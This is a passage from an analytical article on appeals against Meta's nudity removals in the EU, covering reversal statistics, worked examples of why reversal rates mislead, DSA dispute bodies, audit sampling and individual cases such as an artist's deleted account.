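Advertisers did worse on appeal. Meta removed 881,658 advertisements and commercial listings for nudity on the two services combined. Users appealed 3% of these removals, and 29% of the appeals succeeded. The stricter advertising rules may explain part of the difference.

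Users, including artists, can also appeal demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people. Facebook demoted about 497,000 posts for nudity, and users appealed 86,405 of these decisions. Instagram demoted 1.85 million, and users appealed 489. Appeals succeeded at similar rates, 56% on Facebook and 53% on Instagram, but they reversed about one demotion in ten on Facebook and one in 7,000 on Instagram. Perhaps few Instagram users learn of a demotion or find the option to appeal it.

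### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users choose which removals to appeal, so a 59% reversal rate doesn't mean that 59% of all removals were wrong. In an invented example, a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Appeals reverse 80% of the wrongful removals that users challenge and none of the correct ones.

| | Wronged users appeal more | Everyone appeals equally |
|---|---|---|
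| Appeals against wrongful removals | 600 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 450 | 1,800 |
| Posts restored | 480 | 160 |
| Reversal rate | 46% | 8% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 10% | 10% |

The platform is equally accurate in both columns, but one reversal rate is almost six times the other.

Reviewers can also repeat the original mistake. If they misapply a health exception the same way the software did, every appeal fails and the reversal rate is zero, even though every removal was wrong. Human reviewers repeated the software's mistake when they rejected the bare-chested couple's appeals. Reviewers may also restore posts that break the rules. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

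The EU figures are therefore consistent with a wide range of error rates. On the two services, Meta restored about 434,000 of the 4.59 million nudity posts it had removed after users appealed. If those were the only wrongful removals, about 9% of removals were wrong. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones were overturned, the share would be 57%. The true share is above 9% and probably below 57%.

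Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Meta reversed 21% of appealed nudity removals on Instagram in the second quarter of 2022, compared with 59% in the EU in early 2025. The software may have become less accurate, or appeal reviewers may have become more lenient. The two figures also cover different sets of users.

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate" for each EU language, the share of automatically removed posts that it later restored. Danish had a higher rate than Spanish on Instagram (22.1% against 6.1%) but a lower one on Facebook (16.2% against 20.6%). These rates aren't good evidence of how accurate moderation is in each language, because they cover all policies and depend on what people post and how often they appeal.

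### The EU's dispute bodies

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets independent bodies settle disputes between users and platforms out of court. Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's media regulator certified, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It began with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust and charges platforms, not users, for each dispute it decides.

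The Centre asks the platform for the disputed post. The Centre's staff then judge, with reference to human rights, whether the removal was consistent with the platform's own policies, including the exceptions. They would therefore normally uphold a removal that Meta's nipple rule clearly requires. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but they don't have to carry out the decision.

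In March 2025, a user in Poland disputed Facebook's removal of an image of a man examining himself for testicular cancer. Appeals Centre Europe found that Meta's exception for self-examination applied and recommended restoring the image with a warning screen, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude with blurred nipples. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

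Appeals Centre Europe's staff reviewed 229 nudity removals between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned 111 (48%), according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The earlier report gave an overturn rate of 57% for nudity, but that figure also included posts that platforms had left up. Including such posts in the later period gives 49%. The reports overlap by five months and the samples are small, so the fall from 57% to 49% could be due to chance.

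The Centre found for the user in 88% of its 10,285 decisions, but 72% of all decisions were "default decisions", which it makes when a platform hasn't supplied the post within 30 days. A default decision records the platform's failure to cooperate and is not evidence of whether the removal was correct. About two thirds of the decisions on removed posts were default decisions, so the 229 nudity cases that staff could examine may not be typical of those users submitted.

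Winning a dispute also doesn't guarantee that the content is restored. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 241 decisions about Instagram from dispute bodies, 195 of which went against it. It reports implementing the decisions in 23% of disputes. Delay is another weakness. The Centre took 65 days on average, so a charity that lost a post at the start of Pink October would typically have heard back in December.

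### How appeals can widen a gap

In a hypothetical example, a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups. Group A appeals 30% of its removals and group B appeals 10%. In both groups, 80% of the appeals succeed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 300 | 100 |
| Posts restored | 240 | 80 |
| Errors that remain | 760 | 920 |

If each group had posted 20,000 allowed images, both would have started with a false positive rate of 5%. Appeals lower the rates to 3.8% and 4.6%, which creates a gap of 0.8 points and raises the ratio between them from 1 to 1.21. The reversal rate is 80% for both groups, so a platform that checked only that figure would conclude that it treated them equally.

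More accurate appeal decisions would make this gap larger. If every appeal succeeded, 700 errors would remain in group A and 900 in group B. Total errors would fall from 1,680 to 1,600, while the difference between the groups would grow from 160 to 200. In general, if a group appeals a share a of its wrongful removals and a share s of those appeals succeed, the share of errors that remains is

1 − a × s

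Appeals can also narrow a gap. If group A had started with 1,500 wrongful removals and appealed half of them, 900 would remain, slightly fewer than in group B. Meta's EU reports break down appeals by rule, not by user group, so it is unknown which pattern applies to women, LGBTQ users or health educators.

Practical obstacles probably make some users less likely to appeal than others. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in seven languages, so a Portuguese or Romanian speaker has to use another language. A health organisation with a communications team can contest a removal for weeks, while an individual patient may give up.

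### Human review and audits

In its 2021 breast-cancer decision, the Oversight Board made two recommendations that address these weaknesses. It asked Meta to let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person, and to continuously audit a statistically representative sample of automated removals so that the company could reverse mistakes and learn from them.

Meta replied in 2021 that people reviewed most appeals and that anyone could appeal a nudity removal to a human reviewer, except when COVID-19 limited its capacity. It added that software could also be useful for second reviews, citing the accuracy it requires of automated removals. In 2025, the Oversight Board recorded that Meta had declined the recommendation and quoted its exception for limited capacity, which by then no longer mentioned COVID-19.

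A second review helps most when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which Meta's point about accuracy overlooks. Suppose software wrongly removes 10% of health posts, every affected user appeals, and the second reviewer is also wrong about 10% of health posts. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of health posts wrongly stay down. If the second reviewer is a model that misreads the same posts, all 10% stay down. A person may also make the same mistakes as the software, but a copy of the same model almost certainly will.

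A human reviewer also needs to understand any text that accompanies an image. Meta classes nudity as "language agnostic" and assigns it to a global pool of about 4,600 reviewers who don't specialise in a language, on the grounds that such content generally contains no language. That is sensible for a bare breast with no caption, but a mastectomy photograph may be allowed because of what its caption says. If the caption is in Czech, a reviewer who can't read Czech needs a translation to apply the exception.

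Social Media Today reports that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the company's next report. With fewer people, Meta is more likely to need its exception for capacity limits, unless its language models reduce the number of posts that need human review.

The proposed audits would find mistakes that appeals can't, because a random sample includes users who never complain. They needn't be large. To estimate the share of wrongful removals, e, to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a platform needs a sample of about

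n = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) / d²

If a fifth of removals are wrong, auditors would need a sample of about 680 to estimate that share within 3 percentage points, a tiny fraction of the nudity posts that Meta removes in the EU in six months. Comparing two groups would take a sample of roughly that size from each. Health posts are so rare that a general sample might contain none, so auditors would have to sample them separately. They would also need the captions and a good knowledge of the exceptions, or they would approve wrongful removals.

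Meta's response to this recommendation is less clear. In one summary decision, the Oversight Board noted that Meta had described the audits as work it already did but had published no evidence of this. In its May 2025 decision on the 15 breast-cancer posts, the Board considered the recommendation unaddressed because Meta had merged it with the separate one on detecting text in images. The Board concluded that a commitment to both human appeals and audits "seems necessary" given the errors.

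Three months later, Meta wrote in its EU reports that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by software and reviewers. Its precision figures also rest on samples, so it clearly does some auditing. Meta hasn't published how often the audits find wrongful removals of health or art posts, or whether it restores those posts.

### When one appeal corrects many posts

A successful appeal can affect other posts in two ways. Meta uses reviewers' decisions on posts to refine its classifiers, so a restored mastectomy photograph can become an example of allowed nudity. Meta also monitors how often users appeal against each automated tool's decisions and how often they win. If these rates look abnormal, engineers may have people check a sample of the tool's recent decisions, or may withdraw the tool.

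Training passes on mistaken refusals too, and because restored posts come mostly from users who appeal, groups that rarely do so contribute fewer corrections.

The second way is through Meta's image banks, because taking a picture out of a bank also protects users who would never have appealed. In the invented example, if all 2,000 wrongful removals had been copies of the same breast self-examination drawing, a few successful appeals could have led Meta to restore all of them, which would have closed the gap between the groups.

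The Colombian police cartoon, a case from outside nudity moderation, shows how this can fail. The cartoon got into the image bank even though two reviewers had to agree on each image. Users won 98% of their 215 appeals, but this did not get it taken out of the bank. The user whose case reached the Oversight Board was one of the few who lost. On appeal, Meta dropped its original reason, a rule on dangerous organisations, and upheld the removal of the user's post under its rule on violence and incitement.

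After the Board took the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals, along with the penalties on users' accounts. Meta did not allow the Board to disclose how many times it had removed the cartoon, so the number of affected users who never appealed is not public.

The Board asked Meta to recheck banked images that attract many successful appeals, to set time limits for removing mistakes from the banks, and to publish the banks' error rates for each policy. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, some teams flagged images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of matching images after a few successful appeals until someone rechecks it. Reviewers could also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank so that the software would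 no longer act on it.

Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That concern is fair, but without the figures nobody outside Meta can tell whether the circuit breaker works, for nudity or anything else. Banks also do little for original photographs, because each picture of a mastectomy scar is different and a correction to one won't apply to the next.

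### What users experience

Riccio and colleagues interviewed 14 censored artists for *Exposed or Erased*. The artists described professional, financial and emotional consequences, and said that censorship had affected their art. The paper identifies a pressing need for transparency and ways to challenge decisions, and calls for artists and other affected groups to help govern moderation. Because the researchers chose people who had been censored, the interviews show how a removal can affect an artist but not how often appeals fail.

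Some users get a post or account back only by going around the appeal process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection of abortion-related cases includes ignored appeals, and EFF's *Stop Censoring Abortion* (2025) reports that users often needed a direct connection to Meta to get an account restored. These cases are self-selected, but if a contact inside the company can reverse a decision that an appeal did not, the outcome depends partly on whom the user knows, which favours established organisations over individual patients and artists.

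In 2026, users have complained that no person seems to read their appeals. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a New York Times investigation of users who lost accounts and then received automated refusals. One of them, Camille Hanson, ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused the business of fraud, rejected the appeal after a week and said no further review was possible. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals.

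Meta replied that its new tools make fewer mistakes than staff and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The reply doesn't establish whether people or software handled the appeals. In March 2026, Meta had said that people would handle high-impact decisions, such as "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". The two descriptions could both be accurate if software rejects some appeals before they reach the stage that Meta calls final. None of the cases Constantin describes concerns nudity. Meta's statement covers disabled accounts, so it doesn't guarantee a human decision for someone who has lost a single post.

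Outside review of disabled accounts has been weak. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts by March 2026, and nudity was among the most common reasons for suspension. Platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in about a third of those. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board has agreed to examine, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

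The artist and journalist Emma Shapiro is now testing the EU rules. Since 2017, Shapiro has invited women and others who present as female to contribute photographs of their nipples, which become stickers for public places. Dawson (2026), in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*, reports that Meta suspended the project's account after a video of a pole covered in the stickers. Meta's stated reason was "account integrity", which usually covers violations such as spam and impersonation. Shapiro used the one-click appeal, and Meta permanently deleted the account the next day, 8 December 2025.

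It is unclear whether the nipples on the stickers triggered the suspension. If they did, the stated reason left no obvious way to argue that the video was art. Shapiro's lawyers said the appeal gave no opportunity to explain anything. Such appeals can succeed. Meta restored about 2.9 million Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025 after 8.5 million appeals against account-integrity terminations. But a reviewer who receives no explanation from the user has no more context than the system that made the first decision.

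Shapiro's lawyers have taken the case to User Rights, another dispute body, which confirmed in June 2026 that it had contacted Meta. They have also complained to Spain's competition regulator that Meta broke the Digital Services Act by giving no clear reasons, acting disproportionately and denying Shapiro an effective way to complain.
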